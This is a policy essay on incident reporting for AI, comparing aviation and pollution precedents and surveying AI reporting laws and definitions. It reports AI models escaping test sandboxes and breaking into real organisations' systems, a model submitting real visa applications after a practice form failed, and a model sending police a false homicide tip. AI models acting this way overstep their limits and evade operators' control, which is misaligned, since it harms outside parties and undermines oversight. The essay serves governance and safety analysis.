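# Incident Reporting for AI: What Aviation, Oil Spills, River Pollution and Acid Rain Do and Do Not Show

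## What incident reporting is and how it came to AI

Incident reporting is the practice of telling an outside body, such as a regulator or a shared database, that something has gone wrong or nearly gone wrong, so that people can find out why and keep it from happening again. Airlines, nuclear plants, hospitals and chemical works all do it, partly because the law requires it and partly out of professional habit. It is mostly called "adverse event reporting" in medicine and "incident reporting" in transport and workplace safety. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the choice of name matters little.

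Since 2018, researchers have been trying to apply incident reporting to AI. The US government also took up the idea in 2026, after AI models broke into outside organisations' computers during tests.

### A fire in the cockpit

The basic vocabulary comes from aviation, and McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, explains it with a small fire in a cockpit. Aviation counts the fire as an incident if the crew put it out quickly, and as an accident if it burns them while they are putting it out. The same cause, such as a chafed cable behind a panel, could lead to either outcome. Whether anyone is hurt can depend on chance, for example on who was sitting nearest the extinguisher.

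An accident is an event in which serious harm occurred. "Incident" is a much broader term, covering anything that caused harm or raised the risk of it. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a fire that went out in time. A hazard is a standing condition that could lead to one of these events, such as a chafed cable that may sit behind a panel for years before anything happens. Statutes and agencies define these terms differently, and some list near misses separately from incidents, so a count of "incidents" means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

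Events that hurt nobody are worth reporting because they are usually more common than accidents and happen earlier. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argues that near misses can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing, beyond the single failure that an accident reveals. An airline that studied only accidents that injured its crews would have few cases to learn from, and each would already have caused serious harm.

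An aircraft fire caused by an overheated cable illustrates how reporting differs from activities often confused with it. A smoke detector monitors continuously, whether or not anything is burning. An auditor checks, even when nothing has gone wrong, that the extinguishers are full and the maintenance log matches the aircraft. Reporting starts only after a fire or signs of one, when the captain writes down what happened and sends it to someone who was not on board. An investigator then takes the panel apart to learn why the cable overheated. Remediation means stopping a harm, repairing its effects and compensating the people it hurt, which here involves putting out the flames, replacing the scorched panel and paying for the crew's treatment. The airline can do all of this and still have the same badly routed cable in every other aircraft it owns.

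### The five steps

A full system therefore has five steps: someone notices an event, someone reports it, someone investigates it (preferably not the person who reported it), the people responsible correct the fault, and others who could make the same mistake learn about it. The last step leads back to the first, since an airline that has read about a chafed cable knows where to look for one in its own fleet.

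Each step can fail even when the others work. In the summer of 2026, for example, the loop only partly worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

AI incidents can go unnoticed for months. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a sealed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic, a rival developer, then checked its own tests. According to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began on 23 July and reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day they had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest activity dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

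SecurityWeek reported that the first review had missed a separate batch of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The batch included a fourth break-in, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months and was discovered because METR had asked for files. Even a strict duty to report could not have revealed it sooner, because nobody knew about it.

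Anyone reporting an incident has to decide whom to tell. Anthropic notified its testing partner, Irregular, and the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidelines from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), treats coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and sharing information with the public as separate jobs. The separation makes sense because the audiences need different things. A company whose passwords were stolen needs to know immediately, including details that would be reckless to publish. A government office can wait a little, but it wants reports it can compare with others.

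Reports can also come from outside the firm that built the model. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing.

Investigation looks for causes. Anthropic traced its three July cases to a misunderstanding with Irregular. The written instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but the test machines were connected. Neither firm knew about the open connection until they went looking. This is Anthropic's account of its own failure, and a company in that position knows more than anyone else but also has more to lose. Aviation deals with this problem by having accidents investigated by an independent body that neither runs flights nor regulates them. AI companies have so far improvised.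 Anthropic turned to METR. In the Hugging Face case, two independent research firms published technical reports on the same day in August as OpenAI, which was still withholding some information (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*).

Pausing an activity ends the immediate danger but does not correct the underlying fault. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused its external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its in-house tests. To correct the fault, Anthropic promised to watch test transcripts continuously for unexpected behaviour, build better tools for investigating them, and check its vendors' set-ups more rigorously.

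The fifth step worked rather well in this case. OpenAI's report prompted Anthropic to review old transcripts, and within ten days Anthropic reported three further incidents. It also urged other laboratories to carry out similar reviews. But this all depended on goodwill. OpenAI could have told only Hugging Face, and Anthropic might then have had no particular reason to look.

Replacing goodwill with a standing reporting system first requires some design decisions. Bommasani and Singer's group, which wrote at the request of California's governor, lists four: which events to report, what information to include, who must report and who may, and who can see the results. Typically, businesses must report, while users and members of the public may choose to. The group favours that mixture for AI. It also advises starting with a short list of harms, because very broad criteria in earlier systems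 have sometimes made the useful reports hard to find among the rest.

They count low cost as one of the attractions, since a company pays for a report only when an incident has happened. This is true of the second step, sending reports, but much less true of the third, because reading them properly takes a staff. They also cite an estimate that reviewing mandatory cyber-incident reports will cost the federal cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be far larger.

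### How the idea reached AI

The AI Incident Database came first. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) dates the start of the work to late 2018 and names aviation and nuclear power as the models, because both systematically collect reports of their failures. By the time of its founding paper in 2020, the database held more than 1,000 reports from the popular, trade and academic press, grouped under numbered incidents. Incident 3, for example, grouped 18 reports on the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes. The numbering followed the example of CVE, a public list in computer security that gives each disclosed software flaw an identifier anybody can cite.

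A collection like this does the fifth step well but has little influence over the others. Journalists notice most of the incidents, and companies have no duty to tell the editors anything. The same is true of the AI Incidents Monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The monitor uses a machine-learning model to find AI incidents in the news, and it sorts events into incidents and hazards. Some of its text is also machine-generated. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) carries the label "AI generated" on its summary of the July break-ins.

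Researchers and advisers later pressed governments to run stronger reporting systems. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a federal panel, recommended adverse event reporting for AI, and some of the people behind that recommendation then wrote the California report of June 2025. California and the European Union require reporting by law, but only for the most serious events.

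Even so, in June 2026 McGregor wrote of a likely impasse. Companies and governments had always been expected to contribute to a shared pool of incident data, but after eight years they mostly had not. Companies feared that a frank record of harm would be shown to a jury. A bill introduced in Congress that month, H.R. 9333, was intended to define the many competing terms and open a path to federal reporting.

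The July break-ins came next, followed by a stranger set of events. In early October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had filed 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. According to Hoefer, the model's task was to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form and submitted that. The department processed none of the applications, and nobody had hacked anything. In a separate case in July, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic discovered the tip in late September and told the police in early October, and the police complained about the delay.

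The White House responded on 9 October, when its Super Intelligence Force, a new task force named after the administration's term for the most advanced AI, declared that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy the harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional", its leaders wrote in a statement that Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. They wanted remediation for the people and agencies affected and, separately, safeguards to prevent a repeat. They named no penalty for companies that failed to disclose incidents.

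Within a week, on 15 October, the task force adopted its charter, and its vice chair Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, took on building a reporting system for the laboratories. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) relays a White House account that the meeting did not cover new laws or rules. A day later, NIST, NSA and CISA released the guidelines, which set out ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover, report. The stages overlap heavily with the five steps above, except that the agencies add preparation at the start. Their practices include keeping evidence and verifying containment before any agent is put back into use.

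The guidelines also named the new kind of event a "control incident". In a control incident, an AI agent, a system that acts on its own towards a goal, takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach the limits its operator set. The event counts even if no outsider is harmed. The visa applications look very much like a control incident, and they would have been hard to classify under older cybersecurity categories, which are meant for events in which a computer system is the victim.

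American officials call incident reporting an obligation, but the task force's demand came without a statute or a stated penalty, and the detailed practices are voluntary. If a company blog post, Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, is right, by mid-November the task force had moved from warnings to incentives and was advising agencies to limit the liability of firms that report. Separately, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the task force has given frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

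### Two families of precedent

Most of the people who brought incident reporting to AI have had one kind of precedent in mind, industries that report their failures. The favourite is aviation, which has crash investigators and a confidential reporting system run by NASA. Others are nuclear power and medicine, where schemes include the American system for collecting reports of adverse events after vaccination. In all these fields, an identifiable event happens on a known day, usually to known people, and somebody can write it down.

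The other family is pollution. Of its three cases, oil spills fit that description best, river pollution less well, and acid rain least. An oil spill has a date and usually someone identifiable who is responsible. A factory may discharge pollutants into a river every day for years, and it often takes the measurements itself. Acid rain came from many chimneys, most of them working as designed, and fell on lakes and forests hundreds of miles away.

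## The argument from other industries, premise by premise

People who want incident reporting for AI usually begin with air travel. Written out in full, their argument goes like this:

1. Aviation and several other dangerous or dirty fields became much safer or cleaner.
2. Systematic reporting of failures was a substantial cause of the improvement.
3. AI shares the conditions under which reporting worked.
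4. So AI should have systematic reporting too.

Advocates rarely state every step. When McGregor introduced the AI Incident Database in 2020, he stressed the first two. McGregor wrote that much of the improvement in air safety came from a shared record of past accidents and incidents, and that deaths per passenger mile had fallen 81-fold since 1970. A shared record would also make AI safer, because people would consult it before making a mistake. For example, the risk officer at a social network that is about to launch automatic translation might search the database and find that a machine once translated a user's "good morning" as "attack them", and that police arrested the user. The officer cannot prevent every bad translation, but can at least label the text as machine-translated.

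In *How to deal with an AI near-miss*, Shrishak (2023) proposed moving reporting earlier, before there is any harm for a journalist to notice, by giving the companies that build and use AI an incentive to report their near misses. Shrishak saw no need to design a system from scratch, since aviation already had a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive one.

### Premise 1: these fields became safer or cleaner

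This premise is hard to dispute for commercial flying. The 81-fold fall is in a rate, so it already accounts for growth in traffic. The plural "fields" is more doubtful, because advocates choose aviation for its well-known success. Railways, hospitals and dams also have incident reporting, but hardly anyone uses dams as the opening example in a case for AI regulation.

The widest survey of precedents is *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026), by two researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation. It reviews nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Wei and Heim chose industries with well-developed reporting systems, which makes sense for a study of how to design one. But the sample includes no industry without reporting, so it cannot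 show that reporting makes industries safer.

Not every field with incident reporting has done it well, either. For *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), Dixon and Frase of CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, examined healthcare, transport and cybersecurity. They found that because healthcare used voluntary reporting, some incidents were missing from the data and analysts could not compare the reports they had.

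A defender of the argument can drop the claim that several fields became dramatically safer. One such field is enough to make the question worth asking, and the disappointing fields show which designs to avoid. But the argument then depends very heavily on aviation, and on whether reporting made flying safe.

### Premise 2: reporting was a substantial cause

Engines also became more reliable after 1970, navigation improved, and pilots trained in better simulators. McGregor was careful to write that flying became safe "in part" because of the industry's self-examination. Incident reports may have prompted many of the improvements, or engineers may have made them anyway, and we can't tell which from the falling accident rate.

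*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that the hazards behind Chernobyl, the Bhopal gas leak and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger were well known beforehand, though many people think of these disasters as unforeseeable accidents. It says organisations failed to act on the hazards for social, political and economic reasons. If so, they already had enough information, and another incident report might have changed nothing.

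There are two decent answers to this. The first is that disasters are a biased sample, because a hazard that somebody reports and somebody else fixes never becomes a famous case. The second is that managers with a deadline can overrule a warning that stays inside their organisation, whereas a report to an outside body reaches people who have no deadline to meet. The second answer only works if the outside body can make someone act, yet NASA has no regulatory power over airlines, and that is a large part of why pilots trust the confidential reporting system it runs.

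The evidence from cybersecurity comes closer to measuring an effect. Some American states require companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari which found that this requirement reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report these breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

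These results are useful, though a 10% improvement is much smaller than an 81-fold one. They also fit rather badly with McGregor's account, in which a risk officer searches a database for other people's mistakes. Wei and Heim suggest that deterrence explains the results, because companies may have taken more care if they knew they would have to admit their own mistakes.

### Premise 3: AI shares the conditions

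McGregor conceded at the outset that aviation differs greatly from AI, because air accidents all happen in a well-defined setting and AI can be used in any setting.

Copying aviation's reporting system has proved hard even for railways, although trains have much more in common with aircraft than chatbots do. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a confidential system for reporting close calls, modelled on the aviation one and also run by NASA. According to Wei and Heim, only 23 of the 800 American railroad companies took part, and some of those withdrew because they thought it ineffective.

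Wei and Heim give several reasons why AI might go the way of rail:

- AI developers are in fierce competition, and they have been reluctant to share the details of their models and training data that others would need in order to learn from a failure.
- Aviation incidents stay within aviation. A general-purpose model can cause harm in a bank, a school or a clinic, so many more people would have to take part in reporting.
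- Labour unions help to run some of aviation's voluntary programmes. The AI industry has virtually no unions.
- The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works very closely with the airlines. A similar relationship in AI could lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees.

Good design can overcome some of this. Pesticides also harm people in many settings, including farm workers and shoppers, and the United States collects reports about them from workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and state governments. This reporting network is enormous, but it covers a product whose effects are spread out. Computer security has a simpler solution in CVE, a single list that serves every industry and whose numbering McGregor borrowed.

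Even aviation relies on many kinds of people to report incidents. In the longer 2025 version of their paper, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA records 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports come through one system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff alone supply 7% of the reports and add detail to another 7%. The FAA also runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of employees, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians.

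The law can require reports from companies that will not volunteer them, such as the 777 railroads that stayed away. It does less to ensure the quality of those reports, because a company can comply and still leave out whatever would be most useful to a competitor.

The events of July 2026 are slightly encouraging, because a lesson passed between OpenAI and Anthropic, which are direct rivals. But the lesson, that companies should check what their models did during testing, was easy to share because it gave away no trade secrets.

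### Premise 4: so AI should have it

Someone could accept everything so far and still reject the conclusion, because reporting takes money and attention, and another measure might work better. Wei and Heim acknowledge that they have not done a full cost-benefit analysis, and that other governance practices might be better at producing learning or accountability.

There is also the question of what "it" is. Wei and Heim describe a reporting system by seven design choices:

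| Design choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or holding someone accountable for them |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, other outsiders, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety (the system harms people), security (people attack the system) or rights (for example, a breach of civil liberties) |
| How far the risk has developed | A hazard, a situation that exposes someone to it, a near miss, or actual harm |
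| Enforcement | Voluntary, or required by law |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| What follows a report | Information sharing, public disclosure, an audit or regulatory action |

The policy goal determines many of the other choices. A system meant for learning tends to be voluntary and non-punitive, and a body without regulatory power often runs it, because companies will not volunteer mistakes to an agency that might fine them. In one survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from use in court. A system meant for accountability tends to be mandatory and to send its reports to a regulator. Very few systems achieve both goals, and Wei and Heim suggest a government that wants both may have to build two separate systems.

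The two kinds of system also collect different events. Mandatory reporting generally covers severe harm, such as deaths and serious injuries. Most incidents are milder. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents hurt nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A legal duty to report everything would produce more reports than the regulator could handle, but a duty limited to the worst cases misses most of the incidents people could learn from.

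Mandatory systems can also fail because they are badly drafted. American carmakers had to give the road safety regulator documents about safety defects, but the requirement didn't make clear which ones. Some manufacturers told investigators that there was no defect, or that the defect was unrelated to safety. One later recalled its cars for the same fault. In cybersecurity the problem is duplication, because 22 federal agencies impose at least 45 reporting requirements.

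CSET proposes combining all the main kinds of reporting. The law would require organisations to report certain incidents. Individuals and groups could voluntarily report whatever the law did not cover, and members of the public, journalists and watchdogs would have their own easy way to report. Every report would go to a body outside the company concerned. A central framework would set minimum requirements and a standard way of classifying incidents, which agencies could adapt to their own fields. A separate agency would investigate the significant cases.

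This hybrid makes sense because each channel picks up things the others miss. Its weak point is the boundary between them. A company may report a near miss to the voluntary system in confidence, then discover a month later that someone was hurt, which brings the event under the mandatory system. If the regulator can then use the first report against the company, companies will largely stop making voluntary reports. Any government that adopts the hybrid will have to decide what may pass from one channel to another before such a case arises.

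### Pollution makes a different argument

The comparison with pollution also supports reporting, but it does not rely on shared learning. It starts with a factory whose smoke harms people who neither work there nor buy its products, a harm economists call an externality. The owner has no commercial reason to take this harm into account, and the neighbours will struggle to prove in court whose smoke made them ill. So the law should make the owner prevent the harm, pay for it or clean it up, and the authorities cannot enforce any of this unless they know what the factory releases.

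On this argument, a report of an oil spill is worth having even if no other shipping company ever reads it. The argument also does not depend on companies caring about safety, since its premise is that they will not care enough if left alone.

Legal scholars first applied this reasoning to personal data. *The Glass House Effect* (Hirsch, 2014) compared Big Data to a huge oil tanker steering between hackers, criminals and human error, and called oil pollution law a success story that privacy law could borrow from. Hirsch has also proposed a federal "Data Release Inventory", in which companies would report each year how much data they had released, on purpose or by accident. Unlike aviation reporting, the inventory would collect running totals, much as an environmental regulator might collect a factory's yearly emissions figures.

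Ben-Shahar (2018) argues in *Data Pollution* that Hirsch, who worried about the people whose data a company holds, should have worried about everyone else. When political groups used Facebook's data to spread false advertisements around the 2016 American election, this harmed everyone affected by the result, including people who had never opened a Facebook account.

Ben-Shahar has little faith in telling victims about a breach, because most people ignore the notice, and sensibly so, since banks usually cover losses from fraud. Lawsuits fail because victims cannot show which breach led to which theft. Cleanup, the main aim of hazardous-waste law, is largely impossible when anyone can copy the leaked data freely. Ben-Shahar would rather put a price on the harm, through a small tax on collecting data, fines that match the expected damage, and compulsory insurance so that companies can pay the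 fines.

Setting those fines would be difficult. Ben-Shahar suggests starting from the average loss to a victim of identity theft, about $1,500, and the chance that an exposed person becomes a victim, perhaps 14% to 30%. Multiplying the two gives a fine of $210 to $450 per person. For the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax, which exposed 143 million people, the total would be roughly $30 billion to $64 billion. Ben-Shahar also quotes a survey that put the cost of all identity fraud in the United States at $16.8 billion for a year. Some losses from a breach may arrive years later, but the two figures are still hard to reconcile. The harm from a distorted election would be far harder to price than identity theft.

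In *Algorithmic Pollution*, Marjanovic, Cecez-Kecmanovic and Vidgen (2021) then extended the idea from data to software decisions, using "pollution" for the harm from automated decisions in welfare, healthcare, policing and similar services. They insist that this is not an analogy. People spoke of social and moral pollution long before they spoke of polluted rivers, and the paper argues that these harms are pollution in that older sense.

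Marjanovic and colleagues also disagree with Ben-Shahar about the aim. Ben-Shahar thinks pollution only needs a price, while they want to eliminate it because they consider any level of harm to be harm. They call for prevention, detection, redress, mitigation and education. Detection would rely on reports from the people affected, or from those acting for them, collected through a society-wide system. An independent regulator would have the power to act on harm, but no single authority would control detection. They leave open what is probably the hardest question in the scheme, which is who should be held responsible for harm that arises when several automated systems feed into one another.

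*AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (Thomas and Bartolo, 2022) gives an example of how much individual reports can miss. When the American authorities began using ID.me, a facial identification service, for unemployment benefits, the software failed to recognise a man named Bill Baine, and he went without benefits for months. In the three weeks after ID.me was introduced, the number of people receiving benefits fell by 40%. Some of those who stopped receiving them were presumably fraudsters, but nobody knows how many were people like Baine. Baine could have filed an incident report about his own case, but only someone counting recipients could have seen the 40% fall.

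Thomas and Bartolo draw here on the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, who points out that environmental damage often builds up from releases that are each too small to matter. European environmental law has ways to show harm to society as a whole, so a case doesn't have to rest on one person's rights. Smuha sees a similar need in AI, where it can be just as hard to prove what caused a harm.

### Objections to arguing by analogy

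Some critics distrust arguments from other industries altogether. *Big Data Is Not Big Oil* (Scholz 2020) traces the slogan "data is the new oil" to a 2006 marketing conference. Executives repeated it because it made data sound valuable, and regulators then adopted it as if it were a considered argument. Scholz points out that oil comes from long-dead plants and animals, whereas data comes from living people. Anyone who treats the two alike can easily forget to ask how a company got its data.

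Scholz also doubts whether Hirsch should use environmental regulation as a model, since Americans have fought over it from the start. This objection is weaker because companies fight effective rules as well as useless ones, so the conflict is not evidence of whether environmental rules work.

Hatz (2025) defends analogy in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Critics of these works commonly point out that AI is software and hard to detect, that private companies lead its development, that it changes quickly, and that nothing like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful despite these differences because it can supply concepts, warn against policies that failed, and make bold proposals respectable enough to discuss.

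All of this is true, but it does not fix the argument from aviation. Hatz accepts that transferring a policy directly requires close similarity between industries, and Shrishak and others mean a direct transfer when they recommend aviation's system for AI.

Anyone dissatisfied with one comparison can easily find another. Hatz lists several from Maas's 2023 review of AI metaphors, including the invention of fire, first contact with aliens, climate change and the human brain. Bogen (2026) writes in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* that each analogy for AI is also a claim about who should be in charge. People who compare AI to nuclear weapons mostly want arms control and a small group of experts with security clearances, while those who compare it to electricity want the government to build infrastructure and leave innovators alone.

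The same goes for the precedents in incident reporting. An advocate who starts from aviation will tend to want a neutral body that companies trust and that cannot punish them, while one who starts from oil spills will want a regulator that can bill companies.

### Six conditions

A precedent is only as good as its fit, and the objections above suggest six things to check.

1. Outsiders can see the event. Pilots, mechanics and airport staff may all notice a bird strike. The victims that Anthropic reached after Claude's break-ins had noticed nothing. If only the company can see an event, any reporting system depends on the company's honesty and on its diligence in looking.

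2. The responsible party is identifiable. An oil tanker has an owner. Harm from AI may involve the developer of a model, a second company that built a product on it and a customer who used the product carelessly, and each can reasonably point to the other two.

3. The technology is stable enough for lessons to last. A warning about a chafed cable is useful for as long as that type of aircraft flies. Even chemicals, as Bogen notes, form a reasonably finite set, whereas AI models keep multiplying and a minor change can make one noticeably more or less safe.

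4. Firms share an interest in safety. Voluntary reporting needs this more than mandatory reporting does. A plane crash can frighten passengers away from every airline, but an AI company might gain customers from a rival's embarrassment.

5. Harm can be traced. Investigators need to connect an injury to its cause before anyone can correct the fault, and a court needs the same connection before it can award compensation. Bill Baine could name the software that turned him away. Someone who loses a job offer because of a ranking system may never learn that the system existed.

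6. Damage can be repaired. An airline can replace a scorched panel, and a company can change its stolen passwords. Nobody can call back data that strangers have copied, and in such cases a duty to clean up shrinks, as Ben-Shahar found, to limiting the harm and paying for it.

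## What counts as a reportable AI incident

Under a federal rule, 49 CFR 830.5, US airlines must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, of any in-flight fire. Because the rule lists in-flight fire by name, a crew that has put out a small cockpit fire does not have to judge whether it was serious enough to report. AI laws mostly leave the developer to judge how much harm an event did, or might have done, before it has to tell anyone outside.

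### Lists of failures

The aviation list also includes a flight control failure, a mid-air collision, a required crew member who is too ill or injured to work, and an engine part that breaks and throws debris anywhere except out of the exhaust. All of these must be reported even if everyone lands safely. The duty to notify immediately covers accidents and the events on the list. It doesn't depend on the vague definition of "incident" in the same regulations, which is any occurrence short of an accident that affects or could affect safety.

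Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, found much the same approach in nuclear power and biology. Nuclear plants must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about anything that sets off a reactor's protection system or emergency cooling, even if the reactor was never in danger. They have between one and 24 hours to report, depending on severity. In 2024 a Connecticut utility reported that one plant's secondary containment, which helps hold in radiation if the core melts, had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested that a meltdown was about to happen. Genetic engineering laboratories have 24 hours to tell the National Institutes of Health that an organism has escaped containment, for example in a spill, even if nobody came close to falling ill.

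A list of reportable events is easy to apply, even at night when the person on duty may have no expert to call. A regulator can also check afterwards whether an event was on the list, so a company cannot excuse its failure to report by saying it believed the risk was small. The carmakers who told investigators that their defects had nothing to do with safety made that kind of excuse.

Ortega, of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that AI has no comparably clear test. The most prominent definition, from the OECD, classes an event as a serious AI hazard if it "could plausibly lead to" a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of human rights or certain other grave harms. Ortega likes that this covers near misses, but the definition is hard to apply. Suppose a developer discovers that someone will use its model to strengthen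 an attack that floods a water treatment plant's computers with traffic. The staff on call would have to decide on the spot what the attack could plausibly lead to, perhaps without anyone who understands water systems.

Ortega proposes that before releasing a model, a developer should write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat, with test results to support each claim. An incident would then be any event that weakens one of the claims. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot meaningfully help a technically skilled person who isn't a cyber expert to intercept communications at an electricity substation. If the developer later finds the model helping someone carry out such an attack, the claim is false and the developer would have 24 hours to tell the government.

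This is neat, but it creates an incentive to claim as little as possible, as Ortega admits. To counter this, Ortega suggests letting the government review each case before release and insist on some broad claims, such as "this AI system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk". Broad claims bring back some of the vagueness, since somebody must still decide whether an event weakens them, and Ortega leaves the standard of evidence for later work. The proposal also covers only models that the public can already use, but the best-known AI incidents of 2026 happened during testing.

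### The definitions side by side

No federal law in the United States clearly requires a company to report that its AI has broken out of a test. State laws fill some of the gap, and *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) lists their deadlines. Europe has one definition of a "serious incident" and two separate duties to report such incidents. The OECD's terms and the American federal guidelines create no duty to report.

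| Rule | What counts | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | "Critical safety incident": theft of or tampering with a frontier model's weights, or loss of control of the model, that causes death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
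| New York, RAISE Act (from the start of 2027) | Essentially the same | Frontier developers, to the state | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from the start of 2027) | Essentially the same | Frontier developers, to the state | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Articles 3(49) and 55 | "Serious incident": an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
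| Commission guidance and code of practice for those models | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Providers that have signed the code, to the AI Office | 2 days for disruption of infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms |
| EU AI Act, Articles 3(49) and 73 | "Serious incident", as above | Providers of high-risk systems, and in some cases the organisations using them, to national authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
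| OECD | Incident: an event in which an AI system leads to harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. Hazard: an event that could plausibly lead to an incident | Nobody has to | None |
| NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026 | Control incident: an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set or human oversight. Control near miss: an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one | Organisations that train or test advanced agents, if they choose to | Voluntary |

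Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. California law defines a frontier developer as a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In Europe, a system is high-risk if it is used for a sensitive purpose such as hiring, regardless of the model's size.

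Most legal duties to report AI incidents apply only to serious harm, and the definitions that include near misses impose no duty to report. This is roughly the reverse of aviation, where the strictest and fastest duty covers engine debris even when it hits nobody. California's clause on deception is an exception in that it requires no injury, though it does require evidence of a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

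Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, argue that the European definition leaves out many harms that people would ordinarily call serious. They also point out that reports under Articles 55 and 73 go to different parts of the EU system, and that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. The California and New York laws do not require public disclosure either, so a company could comply with all of these rules without its rivals learning anything from its incidents.

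California's reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that rarely checks its logs can report an incident long after it happened without missing the deadline. Anthropic took roughly two months to discover that its model had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, and a 15-day limit would have started only then.

### The breach of Hugging Face

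In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of their cybersecurity abilities. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the break-in until Hugging Face told it several weeks later. OpenAI later allowed METR to investigate.

The law may not require a report even when an incident seems an obvious candidate for one. A leading developer lost control of its models, and they attacked another company, but California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

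Under SB 53, loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the breach injured nobody. The clause on harm from a catastrophic risk also seems not to apply, since nothing suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion. Only the clause on deception might be arguable, because OpenAI's models did get past the company's controls. But getting past a control is different from deceiving the people who set it, and somebody would also have to show that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

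Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this gap a mistake. Before signing the law, SB 53, Governor Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, which would have covered a model that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm by acting on its own rather than at a user's request. The breach might have met that test, though companies would surely have disputed whether the increase in risk was demonstrable. In August OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

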